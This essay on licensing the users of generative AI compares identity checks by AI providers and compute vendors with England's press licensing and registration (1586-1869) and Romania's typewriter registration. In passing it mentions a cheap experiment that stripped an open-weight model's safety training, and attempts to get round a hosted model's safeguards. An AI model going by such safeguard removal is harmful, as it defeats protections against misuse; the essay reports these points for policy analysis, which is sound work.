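# Licensing the users of generative AI, compared with the registration of presses, typewriters and copiers

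## What it means to license the users of a technology

Licensing the users of a technology means letting people use it only after an authority has identified them and given permission. Drivers need a licence, as do gun owners in many countries. Governments have also applied this rule to machines that copy text. The English Crown applied it to printing presses from the sixteenth century, and communist governments in Eastern Europe applied it to typewriters and duplicators in the twentieth. Since 2025, some developers of generative AI, the software that produces text, images or program code on request, have introduced something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, now ask some customers for a passport or driving licence before opening certain models or accounts to them. Researchers have also proposed checks on anyone who rents large amounts of computing power.

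How much of the experience with registering presses, typewriters and copiers applies to AI depends on details that the word "licence" tends to hide. The example of an ordinary car illustrates most of them.

### Telling an authority, and asking it

Registration is a duty to tell an authority who owns or uses a device or service, and in its pure form the authority cannot refuse to register them. Someone who buys a car, for example, tells a public agency, which files a name and address against the number plate. Licensing makes use depend on permission. To drive the car on the road, a person needs a licence, which an examiner can withhold and a court can withdraw.

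Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, make the same distinction. They describe registration as close to ticking a box, so that government can watch an activity and respond when it goes wrong, and licensing as a process in which officials deliberate before permitting an activity that the law otherwise forbids. They concede that the distinction blurs. American pesticide "registration", one of their cases, is effectively licensing, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the costs and benefits of a product's use before approving it. True registration can also carry severe penalties. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, people who agree to act for a foreign principal have ten days to register with the US Department of Justice, and wilful failure to do so can bring five years in prison.

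An AI company's name for a check is therefore weak evidence of whether it is a licence. OpenAI calls its check "verification", but it works as a licence for the models that require it. According to the help page *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may decline a submission and will not give further details of a particular decision. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a legal dictionary that defines a licence as permission to do what would otherwise be illegal or a civil wrong. A company's permission to use its model is not a licence in this strict sense, because a person whom OpenAI turns away breaks no law by using a rival's model. The neutral term that covers both company and government controls is identity-linked access, which means access to a model or to computing power that depends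 on a verified link to a named person or organisation. A real-name rule is a law that requires an online service to verify its users' identities, and the same proposal notes that China has one for AI systems.

Software also has a kind of licence that does not identify the user. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposes that developers attach conditions to a model, such as a ban on certain applications, and sue those who break them. Anyone may accept this contract, which governs how the model is used. The rest of this history concerns permission given to particular people.

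### Drivers, factories and car models

To reduce road deaths, a government can license drivers, license car makers, or approve each new model of car before it goes on sale. Most early proposals for AI took one of the last two forms. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) considered requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and perhaps an earlier one to build it, since thieves can steal a model before release. Both would have been reserved for the highest-risk activities. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on American regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and proposes requiring developers to argue that a model is safe before they begin developing it. The US government has so far disavowed the idea of licensing. A Hoover Institution paper describes an executive order of June 2026 that invites developers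 to share models with federal evaluators and forbids reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

Two proposals, neither yet in force, would set conditions on who can use AI. *The AI Driver's Licence* would require five to twelve hours of online study, an exam and a valid identity document, but no background check. Independent organisations would issue the licence, and AI companies would have to check that their customers held one. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, instead sort systems into three tiers. Anyone could use the weakest systems anonymously, for learning. Research-grade systems would require registration, proof of identity and usage records as their capability increased, and only vetted organisations could use frontier systems. Toh and Jain want regulators rather than developers to run the tiers.

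A rule addressed to a developer can become a rule about its users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched the models off for everybody. According to ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*, cutting off only foreign nationals would have meant verifying each user's nationality. A provider that does not know its users' nationalities can obey such an order only by shutting out all of them. Access returned on 1 July. The order contained no general demand for identity papers, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that companies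 now had to consider controls based on nationality.

### Four ways to reach a model

Most people use a model through an account on an app or website, and the model runs on servers that the provider controls. The provider can ask users to identify themselves when they open the account, pay, or want a particular function, or when something about the account looks wrong.

Businesses more often use a programming interface, through which their own software sends requests to the model. The provider knows which organisation holds the access key but may know nothing about the thousands of people who use that organisation's product. Similarly, the registration record for a hire car identifies the hire firm, and only the firm can say who was driving.

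A third route is to rent compute, the processing power needed to train or run AI models, from a data centre. The customer brings the model, so its developer may not be involved, and only the data centre can ask questions. The usual proposal is a know-your-customer check, a procedure from banking in which a provider verifies a customer's identity and watches for signs of risk. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that American cloud companies then had no duty to verify identities before selling access to advanced AI compute. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still lists inconsistent customer verification among the gaps at cloud providers.

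The last route, running an open-weight model, needs no provider at the moment of use. Anybody can download the model's trained parameters, or weights, and run them without the developer's permission. Nobody else sees a request made on a private computer, so any check on the user has to come earlier, at a gated download or at the sale of the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a way to build permission into the chip. A cryptographic key unlocks a set amount of computation, and when the key expires, the chip stops or slows down until its operator obtains another. This would work only on chips made with the mechanism.

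The fourth route weakens control over the other three. Users who dislike a check can move to a service that doesn't require it, which is known as displacement. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* uses this to argue against licensing in general, because free models, unlike broadcasting frequencies, are not scarce. The objection is stronger when a free model is good enough for the purpose than when only the strongest model will do.

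### The working parts

Any regime of this kind has five parts, whether it governs cars or chatbots.

| Part | Driving a car | Using a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | The keeper gives an agency a name, an address and the vehicle's details | The user photographs an identity document and takes a selfie |
| Mark | The number plate | The account that the provider's log sets beside each request |
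| Decision | An examiner passes or fails the learner | The provider accepts or declines the applicant |
| Records | The agency's files on keepers and drivers | Identity documents and request logs |
| Penalty | A fine, loss of the licence, prison | Loss of the function or the account |

The mark shapes a regime more than its place in the table suggests. With older machines, it was on the paper. An imprint is the printer's name and address, which the law required on each copy. A type sample is a page from a registered typewriter that the police kept to compare with anonymous texts. The machine identification code is a pattern of tiny dots by which a colour printer or copier marks each page with data such as its serial number. All three let an investigator trace a suspicious page to a machine. A hosted model needs no mark on the page, because the provider can log every request and answer under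 the user's account.

Deciding who should get a licence is difficult because a document proves little beyond a person's name, whereas a driving examiner watches the learner drive. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how AI models handle dangerous biology questions, recommends that some material be open only to verified scientists with institutional oversight. It also lists the obstacles: researchers may share credentials, impostors may fake them, and verifying a person's identity does not establish what they intend.

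Records remain after the decision they were collected for, and a body other than the one that made the decision may hold them. According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the identity images, Anthropic can consult them, and valid legal process can compel their disclosure. People who know such records exist may give up lawful activity because they fear identification or punishment, which is known as a chilling effect.

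Penalties can also fall on someone other than the user. *The AI Driver's Licence* proposes punishing companies that admit unlicensed customers, which would give those companies a reason to refuse anyone who might not be licensed.

### Reasons for wanting names

The most serious reasons for licensing users concern cyberattacks and biological weapons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that AI could help attackers find unknown software flaws and could guide an amateur through obtaining and using a dangerous biological agent. It proposes making such capabilities hard for bad actors to access. Guha and colleagues were sceptical of the biological argument. They found that browsing Wikipedia gave pointers much like those that a widely reported experiment had drawn from chatbots, and they suggested that controlling laboratories and materials might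 do more good. They were judging the models of 2023, and today's are far stronger. Still, licensing adds protection only to the extent that the models offer more help than other sources do.

SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) lists fraud among Anthropic's reasons. When OpenAI announced its check on organisations in 2025, Singh reported in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard* that the official aim was to reduce unsafe use, and that one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* interprets that limit as a barrier to people who open accounts in bulk, sometimes to train rival models on the answers. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), also from China, puts more weight on government pressure: rules to protect minors, export controls, and the need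 to know who is responsible for the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf.

These aims require different facts about the user. Protecting minors requires knowing a user's age, and export control requires knowing their nationality. To stop bulk accounts, a company needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same person, but not who that person is. An anonymous credential, a cryptographic token that proves a fact about its holder without revealing their identity, might be enough for several of these aims, but tracing a criminal requires a name.

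Earlier licensing regimes also had mixed motives. The archive Primary Sources on Copyright, in its commentary on *The newe Decrees of the Starre Chamber for Orders in Printinge*, places England's decree of 1586 in the context of religious controversy and printers' discontent over monopolies. Its commentary on the decree of 1637 cites two historians. One holds that the Stationers' Company, the London printers' and booksellers' guild, promoted the measure for its members' benefit and won government support by promising better safeguards against schismatic books. The other holds that nearly all the new provisions served the guild's monopolies. The title of the Press Act, in British History Online's *Charles II, 1662*, names "seditious treasonable and unlicensed Bookes and Pamphlets" as the target. Colour copiers later added the fear of counterfeit banknotes. A stated danger can be real even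 when the people who administer the remedy profit from it, as when an AI company uses one check to keep out both criminals and competitors.

### Where a model is unlike a press

A press stood on its owner's premises, so officials learned what it had printed by finding copies or searching the building, and they could stop it only by seizing it or frightening its owner. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, where the operator can log every request, limit a user's rate, repair a safeguard or end access at once. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. An operator that can step in after trouble starts has less need to exclude strangers beforehand, but it also holds a record of what people asked in private, which is closer to a library's loan register than to a printer's imprint.

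An open-weight model is more like a press than a hosted model is, because people can run it on their own computers. But it is a file, so it is much easier to move than a heavy press and can be copied at almost no cost. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of one such model for less than $200 in computing. The altered copy can then circulate without the original developer's knowledge.

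A press copies an existing text, which a censor can read before it is printed, but a generative model writes its answer only after a user makes a request. The authority therefore has no manuscript to approve and must judge the user or the request instead. An answer can also lead to harm even if only one person reads it.

Some models can take actions as well as generate text. Toh and Jain grade autonomy from 0, where a system only responds to prompts, to 4, where it can acquire resources, start further agents or alter its own deployment. A level 3 system works for long periods with delegated authority to take outside actions. A user might tell such a system to book a flight or break into a network, which a printing press could not do. For these uses, a driving licence may be a closer comparison than a printer's licence, because the user sets in motion a powerful machine whose actions directly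 affect other people.

The two kinds of regime also differ in whom they cover. Printing was a small trade, and the decree of 1637 could set how many master printers might work and how many presses each might keep. Anthropic said the model it withdrew in June 2026 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Licensing the users of such a model would mean checking much of the reading and writing public.

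The state relied on the printers' own guild to help control presses, so its licensing of printers differs less than it seems from the vetting of AI users by private companies. The decree of 1586, whose text appears alongside the *Proclamation against Erroneous Books*, gave owners ten days to certify their presses to the master and wardens of that guild, the Stationers' Company.

The hardest difference to assess is the kind of harm. A cyberattack or an engineered disease can do harm without persuading anyone, whereas any damage from sedition and heresy came from their influence on readers. Lawyers disagree over whether an identity check for using a model is a prior restraint, a rule that stops expression before it happens instead of punishing unlawful expression afterwards. The answer may vary with the request, since the same account can be used to draft a political leaflet and to probe a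 hospital's network.

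## Licensing printers and registering presses, 1586 to 1869

English governments first licensed printers and later registered their presses. For most of the period from 1586 to 1695, only a few approved people could own a press, and books needed official permission before printing. From 1799 to 1869, anybody could own a press, but the owner had to report it to a county official and put a name and address on almost everything it printed. The stated reason for both systems was fear of sedition. The surviving complaints come largely from people with no seditious purpose, including scholars who wanted cheaper books and printers of handbills about stolen property.

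### Who could own a press

The decrees of 1586 and 1637 came from the Star Chamber, which was the monarch's Privy Council sitting as a court. *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies* (Harvey, 2005) traces the decree of 1586 to lawsuits within the printing trade. The Crown had granted patents, or exclusive rights to print the titles that sold best, such as Bibles, almanacs and school ABCs. By the early 1580s eleven people held the most valuable patents, and poorer printers pirated their books. One of these printers, John Wolfe, who later joined the Stationers' Company and helped it hunt for secret presses, told the Company that he would print all its members' books if he lacked work. The patent-holders sued, and the Crown used the lawsuits to deal with piracy and censorship together.

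The decree confined printing to London and its suburbs, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge. Printing in the provinces ended abruptly, according to the Bristol Historical Association (2019). In London, nobody could set up a new press until the number of master printers, the owners of printing houses, had fallen. If the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London then decided that the country needed another, the Company's governing body chose a candidate for his skill, ability and good behaviour, so a new master printer needed the approval of his future competitors. A church court called the High Commission then admitted him.

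The Company also enforced the decree. Its wardens could search printing houses, bookshops and warehouses, and the decree did not mention a warrant. A printer who hid a press from them lost it, went to prison for a year and could afterwards work only for wages. The wardens arranged for forfeited equipment to be melted, sawn up or battered at a smith's forge, and then had to return the scrap to its owner within three months.

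In 1637 the Star Chamber extended these controls to the suppliers. Carpenters, smiths and founders had to tell the Company before building a press, forging its ironwork or casting type for anyone. The decree named the four type-founders and twenty master printers it allowed. Each printer could keep two presses, or three if he had held high office in the Company, and had to sign a £300 bond that he would print only licensed books. Most could not afford to forfeit that sum. Harvey argues that these were the first English rules to address the volume of print, which was what was new about it. With fewer presses and less type, the trade would produce fewer books, and the censors could keep up with them.

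Limiting the number of masters also left trained men without work. The decree blamed secret printing partly on unemployment among journeymen, the qualified printers who worked for wages. It therefore obliged a master to take on a journeyman the Company sent him, even if he didn't need one, and made it an offence for the journeyman to refuse the job.

### Permission for each book

A publisher first took the manuscript to a bishop's chaplain, who read and signed it. He then took it to Stationers' Hall, where the wardens checked for the signature and any cuts the chaplain had ordered, and added their own names. A clerk copied the title into the Company's register and charged sixpence. The chaplain was concerned with doctrine and politics. The Company's members also had a commercial reason to use the register, because it recorded who had the exclusive right to print the book.

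Two bishops could not read everything printed in London, so in 1588 Archbishop Whitgift appointed eight senior and four junior readers to help. The decree of 1637 divided the work by subject. Judges approved law books, the secretaries of state approved history and politics, the Earl Marshal approved heraldry, and the bishops and universities approved the rest. The licenser kept a copy of the approved text so that nobody could alter it afterwards without his knowledge.

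Licensers varied in how carefully they read. Thomas Buckner, one of the archbishop's chaplains, licensed William Prynne's *Histriomastix* after reading only sixty pages. A licence from the proper official did not protect its holder if the government later disliked the book. Prynne lost his ears in the pillory for *Histriomastix*, and Buckner paid a fine of £50.

### How far printers complied

The Company's records show roughly how often the procedure was followed. Harvey reports that about 44% of the books printed in the 1590s had official authorisation, rising to 84% in the 1620s, while the share entered in the Company's register fell from 60% to 49%. He gives all of these as shares of the books printed, but the clerks may have noted an authorisation only when they entered a book. In that case the 84% applies only to entered books, and about 41% of all books printed in the 1620s went through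 the whole procedure, up from 26% in the 1590s. Harvey also cites another estimate, that a third of books were not registered. On any of these readings, a large part of the legal trade ignored part of the procedure.

In 1632 the Stationers' Company ordered printers to print the licence in every book that the Bishop of London had approved, but over the decade it appeared in only about a third of all books. Few people reported offenders, and the Company's fines were small.

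The sources disagree about a limit set in 1615. Harvey reports a Star Chamber decree allowing twenty master printers, the Bristol Historical Association reports an order of the Stationers' Company allowing twenty-two, and British History Online reports an order allowing nineteen presses. The counts of printers after 1660 come from Child, who wrote on the Company's decline.

| Year | Limit in force | Number counted in London |
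|---|---|---|
| 1583 | None | 23 printing houses with 53 presses |
| 1586 | No new presses | 21 printers with 53 presses |
| 1634 | About 20 master printers | 23 master printers |
| 1636 | About 20 master printers | 21 master printers in 19 houses |
| 1660 | None in effect | 60 or 70 master printers |
| 1668 | 20 master printers, to be reached gradually | 35 master printers |

Before the Civil War, the number of printers stayed close to the legal limit. The limit applied to a small group who worked close together and whose established members wanted to keep newcomers out. The master printers had themselves asked for the limit of 1615, to protect the money they had invested in their presses. After the system collapsed in the 1640s, the number of printers roughly tripled. It had fallen by 1668 but was still well above the legal limit, and Child attributes part of the fall to the plague and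 the Great Fire of London rather than to the law.

Counts of known printers also leave out the presses that mattered most to the government. Between October 1588 and August 1589, soon after the first decree, a group of Puritans printed the Marprelate tracts, which attacked the bishops. They moved their press from Kingston, near London, to a country house in Northamptonshire and then to Manchester, where a mishap led to the printers' arrest. The authorities never established who had written the tracts.

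Other authors used foreign printers. About 600 books printed abroad for English readers appeared between 1602 and 1640, while the Company's register for those years has nine entries about action against imports. Customs officers also seized books, but more got in than they stopped. Dutch newssheets also reached London, where printers soon imitated them. In July 1621 James I renewed a proclamation meant to suppress them, but a letter-writer reported the next month that they still came out at least weekly.

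### The Act of 1662 and its surveyor

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and the restored monarchy of 1660 treated the republic's press laws as void. Charles II wanted to replace them quickly, and his secretary of state told the Commons that excessive liberty of the press had been a great cause of the recent rebellion. Parliament passed the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* and stated in its preamble that there was no surer way to prevent seditious books than to reduce and limit the number of presses.

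Treadwell (2002) points out in *The stationers and the printing acts* that most of the text came from the decree of 1637. Parliament restored the limit of twenty master printers, but this time it left the existing ones in business and let death or forfeiture reduce their number. Every printer still had to sign the £300 bond and print his name on his work, and had to give the author's name if the licenser asked for it. A first offence brought a three-year ban from the trade, and a second brought a permanent ban. Anybody who set up a press without telling the Company owed £5, half of which went to whoever sued for it.

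The Act allowed a press at York and exempted one stationer, John Streater, by name. Searchers needed a special warrant to enter the house of a peer or of anybody outside the book trades. An earlier bill had failed the year before because the Commons refused to exempt peers.

The Act also moved power away from the guild. Royal messengers now shared the wardens' right of search, and the suppression of illegal printing passed largely to an official called the Surveyor of the Press (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*). Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, held the post from 1663 to 1688. He could license books and pictures except in fields such as divinity, medicine and law, which the Act reserved for others. He had won the job with a tract arguing that the government could not trust the Stationers' Company, because the printers and booksellers who were supposed to enforce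 the law were undermining it.

L'Estrange believed that there were too many printers for the available work, so that some had to "play the knaves in corners, or want bread". This was a reason to reduce their number over time, but closing a printing house immediately put more of them out of work. The Act, like the decree of 1637, dealt with this by forcing masters to employ idle journeymen.

### Why the Act lapsed

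The Act of 1662 was to last two years. Parliament renewed it repeatedly, let it lapse from 1679 to 1685, revived it, and in 1695 let it expire permanently, though not because of any campaign for a free press. In January 1695 a Commons committee recommended renewing it along with other expiring laws, but the House rejected the suggestion in February without a formal vote. The Lords put the Act back into the bill to renew the other laws. Edward Clarke, the member for Taunton, then took them a list of the Commons' objections, and the Lords gave way on 18 April.

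Clarke was a close friend of the philosopher John Locke, who had written a critical commentary on the Act the year before. Locke mentioned the liberty to print, but he mostly criticized the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". Its members held monopolies over the ancient Latin authors, printed them badly and charged scholars too much. Locke thought it absurd for a living person to own the writings of somebody who had died before printing reached Europe. He suggested that if an author sold a book to a publisher, the publisher's right should end 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the book's first printing.

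The Commons followed him closely, objecting mainly to restraint of trade, the Company's abuse of its position and the monopoly in classical texts. They also warned that a new licenser might bring back a "great Oppression". They said the Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made", and that the ordinary courts could already punish treasonable and seditious books. Deazley agrees with an earlier historian, J. P. Kenyon, that the Company's hold on the trade did more to turn the Commons against the Act than any abstract love of freedom.

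Two features of the law helped to end it. Because it had an expiry date, opponents only had to prevent its renewal rather than pass a repeal. And because Parliament had tied censorship to a private monopoly, anyone unhappy with the price or quality of books also had a reason to oppose the censorship. The Act might have lasted longer if the licensers had been disinterested civil servants.

### The register of 1799

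A century later the French Revolution and a rebellion in Ireland persuaded William Pitt's government that secret societies were planning a rising in Britain. An Act of 1798, which appears in The Statutes Project's *Newspaper Publication Act*, required sworn statements about newspapers' printers, publishers and proprietors, and new statements whenever any of them changed address. The Unlawful Societies Act of 1799 then covered almost everyone with a press.

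*The Unlawful Societies Act 1799* (Prescott, 2000) describes the alarm that led to the Act. A secret committee of the Commons reported in March 1799 that France and domestic traitors were working together through clubs bound by oaths. The radical Francis Place later ridiculed the committee's claim that one such body, the United Englishmen, had forty divisions in London. He said its only members were a few hotheads whom government spies had encouraged, though he had reasons to make the movement look respectable.

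The Act worked through four duties:

- Anybody who had a press or type for printing gave notice to the clerk of the peace, who kept the county magistrates' records. The clerk issued a certificate and passed the information to the Home Office.
- Makers of presses and type also had to register, and sellers had to keep accounts that a magistrate could inspect. An official could thus compare what suppliers had sold with what owners had declared.
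- The printer put an imprint, with his full address, on the front of a single sheet, or on the first and last leaves of anything longer.
- A printer working for payment kept one copy of each job for six months, with the customer's name and address written on it, and showed it to a magistrate on request.

Pitt had first proposed that every publication should carry the names of its author and publisher, but the bill required the printer's name instead, so authors could stay anonymous to readers. A magistrate could use the imprint to find the printer and ask for the file copy, which named the person who had ordered the job. That copy is the nearest thing in the old system to an AI provider's log, since it connected a text with a customer as well as with a machine. But the printer kept it on his own premises and could throw it away after six months.

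The government had no say in what a registered printer produced, and the clerk did not judge whether he was fit to own a press. The same statute required a true licence, which magistrates could refuse, for places that charged admission to lectures, debates or reading rooms. When a member asked whether astronomy lectures would be exempt, Pitt answered that such lectures might be a cloak for sedition. George Tierney, the leader of the opposition in the Commons, still thought the rules for printers were worse than an imprimatur, the old licence to publish, and predicted that the law would create an army of spies and informers.

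The imprint requirement created an offence that was easy to prove. The authorities needed only a copy of the paper to convict a printer of leaving out his address, whereas to convict him of sedition they had to satisfy a jury about the text's meaning and its publisher's intentions. The same penalty applied to anybody who distributed an unmarked paper, so they could act against people handing out leaflets even if they never found the press. But the offence was just as easy to prove when the leaflet was harmless, and the Act gave half of every penalty to the informer.

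### The printers' petition

On 4 March 1811 Henry Martin, a member of the Commons, presented a petition from the printers, booksellers and publishers of the United Kingdom, which is recorded in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The petitioners complained that informers had entrapped printers and prosecuted them over trivial omissions. One printer had given a well-known London street as his address but left out the word "London". A single magistrate decided these cases without a jury. He could not reduce the penalty, and there was no appeal. Informers paid no costs if they lost, and after winning they could prosecute the printer again over another copy of the same sheet.

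The petition's boldest claim was that every publication prosecuted under these provisions had been innocent or even useful. This is the trade's own account, and the petitioners wanted the penalties cut. They explained the pattern by arguing that a man who meant to print sedition would take care not to be caught, while a printer of harmless handbills had no reason to be on his guard.

Martin gave examples when he asked the Commons on 19 March for leave to bring in a bill. Some informers knew that many copies of a Dutch edition of Cicero, from the Elzevir press, lacked title pages, and they asked several printers to supply replacements. A modern printer's address would have shown that the title page was a replacement, so all but one of the printers left it off and incurred penalties of more than £100,000. A witness admitted that he had ordered the pages so that he could inform on the printers.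 The magistrate had no lawful way to spare the accused, and according to Martin he broke the law to do so.

In another case, the bakers of Southampton wanted to explain that the official price of bread made them lose money on every sack of flour. Their printer, Cunningham, was away in Portsmouth when his shop hurriedly printed a thousand copies of their explanation with some fault in the imprint. A magistrate convicted him, fined him £20,000, and could only promise to write to the Home Secretary. Martin understood that the Home Secretary had since granted relief, but doubted that this would stop the informer from suing for his half of the fine.

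The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Spencer Perceval, did not oppose the motion, but he thought it unfair to blame Parliament for punishing carelessness when the Act was easy to understand. William Smith, another member, replied that he had just received a paper issued by Perceval that appeared to break the Act. Others mentioned landlords' printed rent receipts and a guild's printed oaths of allegiance.

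The government made a more serious defence on 5 April. Martin wanted one penalty of £20 for each publication, whatever the number of copies. According to Hansard, the Attorney General answered that this would defeat the purpose of the law, because it would not deter anyone who wished to circulate a mischievous paper. Perceval agreed that such a fine would catch only the careless. They had a point, because a £20 fine for distributing 5,000 anonymous leaflets would be little more than a printing cost to a political society.

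Martin challenged the Attorney General to name any prosecution that had failed because nobody could find the printer. Hansard records no example in reply. It also records no minister naming a seditious paper that had been successfully prosecuted because of the imprint rule, or disputing the petition's claim about innocent publications. This silence is weak evidence, since ministers may have preferred to argue about the future. But the petition's claim is plausible, because the Act rewarded informers regardless of a paper's content. Informers could profit more from a printer with a known shop and enough money to pay than from a secret press, which had neither.

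Sir Samuel Romilly, a leading law reformer, objected that a lone magistrate could impose a penalty that no court would impose for libel, even after a jury's verdict. He and Lord Folkestone would have preferred to repeal the Act of 1799, whose restrictions had outlasted the societies it was aimed at. "The cause was temporary; the effect unfortunately was permanent," Romilly said. Unlike the Act of 1662, it had no expiry date, so Parliament did not have to review it.

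### From £100,000 to £125

The dispute was largely about how the penalty added up over a print run. The Act fined printers £20 for every copy, and the petitioners put an ordinary run at between 250 and 5,000 copies. A printer could therefore be fined £5,000 for the smallest run and £100,000 for a handbill of 5,000 copies. An informer could claim half of the £100,000.

The two sides settled on a limit of 25 penalties for each publication. At £20 each, this cut the maximum for the same handbill to £500. For a run of 5,000, the liability fell by a factor of 200, to two shillings a copy. A magistrate could also reduce each penalty to £5, which made the total £125 and the informer's share £62 10s. The drawback was that the fine stopped growing after 25 copies, so a seditious printer with a large order risked no more than a careless one with a small order.

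The 1811 Act also let convicted printers appeal to the quarter sessions, the county's regular court of magistrates. It exempted many business papers from the imprint requirement, including bills of lading, insurance policies and receipts for money. During the debate, Martin had mentioned a merchant and member of the House who had broken the law for years with his own bills of lading. Before the Act, Parliament had dealt with such cases by passing acts to pardon people who had broken the law by accident.

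Informers kept bringing cases after the penalties were lowered. Manchester (1982), in *The Newspapers, Printers and Reading Rooms Repeal Act 1869*, lists further prosecutions between 1829 and 1839. An Act of 1839 allowed only the government's law officers to prosecute over a missing imprint, and stopped certain proceedings already under way. An Act of 1846 extended the rule to the remaining penalties of 1799, including those for failing to keep a file copy.

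This change was probably more important than the limit of 25. The 1839 section sets a fine of up to £5 per copy with no maximum number of copies, so in theory a run of 5,000 could again cost £25,000. But an informer could no longer collect any of it on his own initiative, and the Attorney General had no personal reason to pursue a case over a baker's handbill. The courts enforced the change strictly. In a 1925 case that Manchester cites, proceedings brought without a law officer's name were void, and the court could not correct the mistake later. Manchester also records that an Attorney General declined to act against *The Economist* in 1959.

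### What Parliament repealed and what it kept

Newspapers faced stricter requirements than handbills for much of this time. The law required a declaration of who printed, published and owned the paper, as well as sureties, people who promised to pay if a court imposed a fine. Sir Francis Vincent told the Commons in 1833, according to Hansard, that this kept respectable people out of publishing and did nothing to deter desperate ones. The printers had argued much the same about the imprint in 1811.

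In 1869 Parliament repealed most of these controls. A trade reference work from the 1870s, reproduced in C82's *Laws relating to printers*, lists the registration of presses and type, the licensing of reading rooms, and the declarations and sureties for newspapers among the requirements abolished. The register of presses had lasted seventy years. Some registrations under the 1799 Act survive in Bedfordshire's county record office, and the British Book Trade Index's *Source List* includes them among its materials for the history of the book trade. Historians use these notices, which printers filed for the Home Office, to help identify the printers.

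The requirements for an imprint and a file copy survived. As it stood in 2024, the *Newspapers, Printers, and Reading Rooms Repeal Act 1869* still requires printers to put their name and address on papers meant for publication, and to keep a copy of each paid job, with the customer's details, for six months. The fines are now at the two lowest levels in English law. A prosecution must begin within three months, and one over the imprint still needs a law officer. Parliament kept the parts that help to trace a particular document and gave up the general list of people who owned the means of printing. The imprint always depended on the printer's cooperation, unlike the hidden dots printed by later colour copiers.

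The law's purpose also changed. Manchester stresses that the original law was directed at treason and sedition, but a 1910 prosecution concerned obscene books. Authorities can use a rule that forces printers to identify themselves against any publication they dislike, and nothing in the surviving sections limits the rule to the danger that justified it in 1799.

### The colonies

Colonial governments copied the model, often without its original justification. New South Wales adopted a version in 1827 to prevent printing and publishing "by persons not known", and Manchester notes that its stated aim did not mention treason or sedition. New Zealand gave the same aim for its Printers and Newspapers Registration Act of 1868, one year before Britain abolished its own register of presses. South Africa passed a Newspaper and Imprint Registration Act as late as 1971, with penalties of up to six months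 in prison. In India, the Press and Registration of Books Act of 1867 required anyone who kept a press to make a declaration before a magistrate, and required books and papers to name their printer and place of printing. Independent India kept that law for more than seventy-five years before replacing it with the Press and Registration of Periodicals Act of 2023, which dropped books from the scheme, moved the registration of periodicals online and reduced the press owner's declaration to a notice.

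## Registered typewriters and locked copiers in communist Eastern Europe

Typewriters went on sale in the 1870s, soon after Britain stopped registering presses. They let people without a press make a few copies of a text at home. Communist Romania ordered owners to register their typewriters with the police in 1950 and imposed stricter rules in 1983. Other communist governments concentrated on controlling duplicators and photocopiers, which could produce hundreds of copies. People copied banned texts under both systems. Romania had far less underground publishing than Poland, probably more because of its secret police and their informers than because of its typewriter register.

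### The Romanian decrees of 1950 and 1983

On 9 July 1950 the Romanian government ordered owners of typewriters and duplicating machines to register them with the militia, the national police. According to the CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950), the aim was to take such machines away from people the regime did not trust. The police would use the register to find the machines and then confiscate them. The government hoped to stop leaflets that attacked it and encouraged sabotage, and the insulting letters its officials kept receiving. The CIA marked the report as unevaluated, so it may reflect only one informant's opinion.

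Under Romania's Decree No. 98 of 1983, a typewriter owner needed authorisation from the militia, which kept the owner's address on file. Buying or inheriting a typewriter also required authorisation, and lending one or renting it out was illegal, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Human rights in Romania* (1989). These rules tied each machine to a named person. If owners could have lent their typewriters freely, police who matched a leaflet to a machine would have learned much less about who had typed it.

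In Ceaușescu's Romania, typewriter owners had to take their machines to a police station, where officers recorded them and took a type sample. They had to return every year. The sociologist Pavel Câmpeanu described the procedure in *Birth and Death in Romania* (1986), an article he smuggled out to New York. He explained that the inspection was meant to show that nobody had tampered with the keys. A repair also required a new sample, because a replaced letter prints differently from the old one.

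The United Nations assigned a Swiss investigator, Joseph Voyame, to examine human rights in Romania, but the government declared his mandate void and never let him in. He relied on documents and on people who had left the country, many of whom he met in Hungary. In *Question of the Violation of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms*, Voyame (1989) also reports yearly checks on photocopiers as well as typewriters.

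The police could refuse permission on very broad grounds. In April 1983 the *Orlando Sentinel*, an American newspaper, reported that Romania was banning typewriters for citizens who posed a "danger to public order or state security". The quotation appears in *Typewriters Declared "Deadly Weapons"* (1983), an article in the émigré magazine The Eighth Hungarian Tribe that attacks Ceaușescu's treatment of Romania's Hungarian minority. Under this wording, the police could refuse an owner they considered dangerous without showing that anyone had used the typewriter unlawfully. The magazine also claims that they confiscated typewriters from people they regarded as enemies without paying for them.

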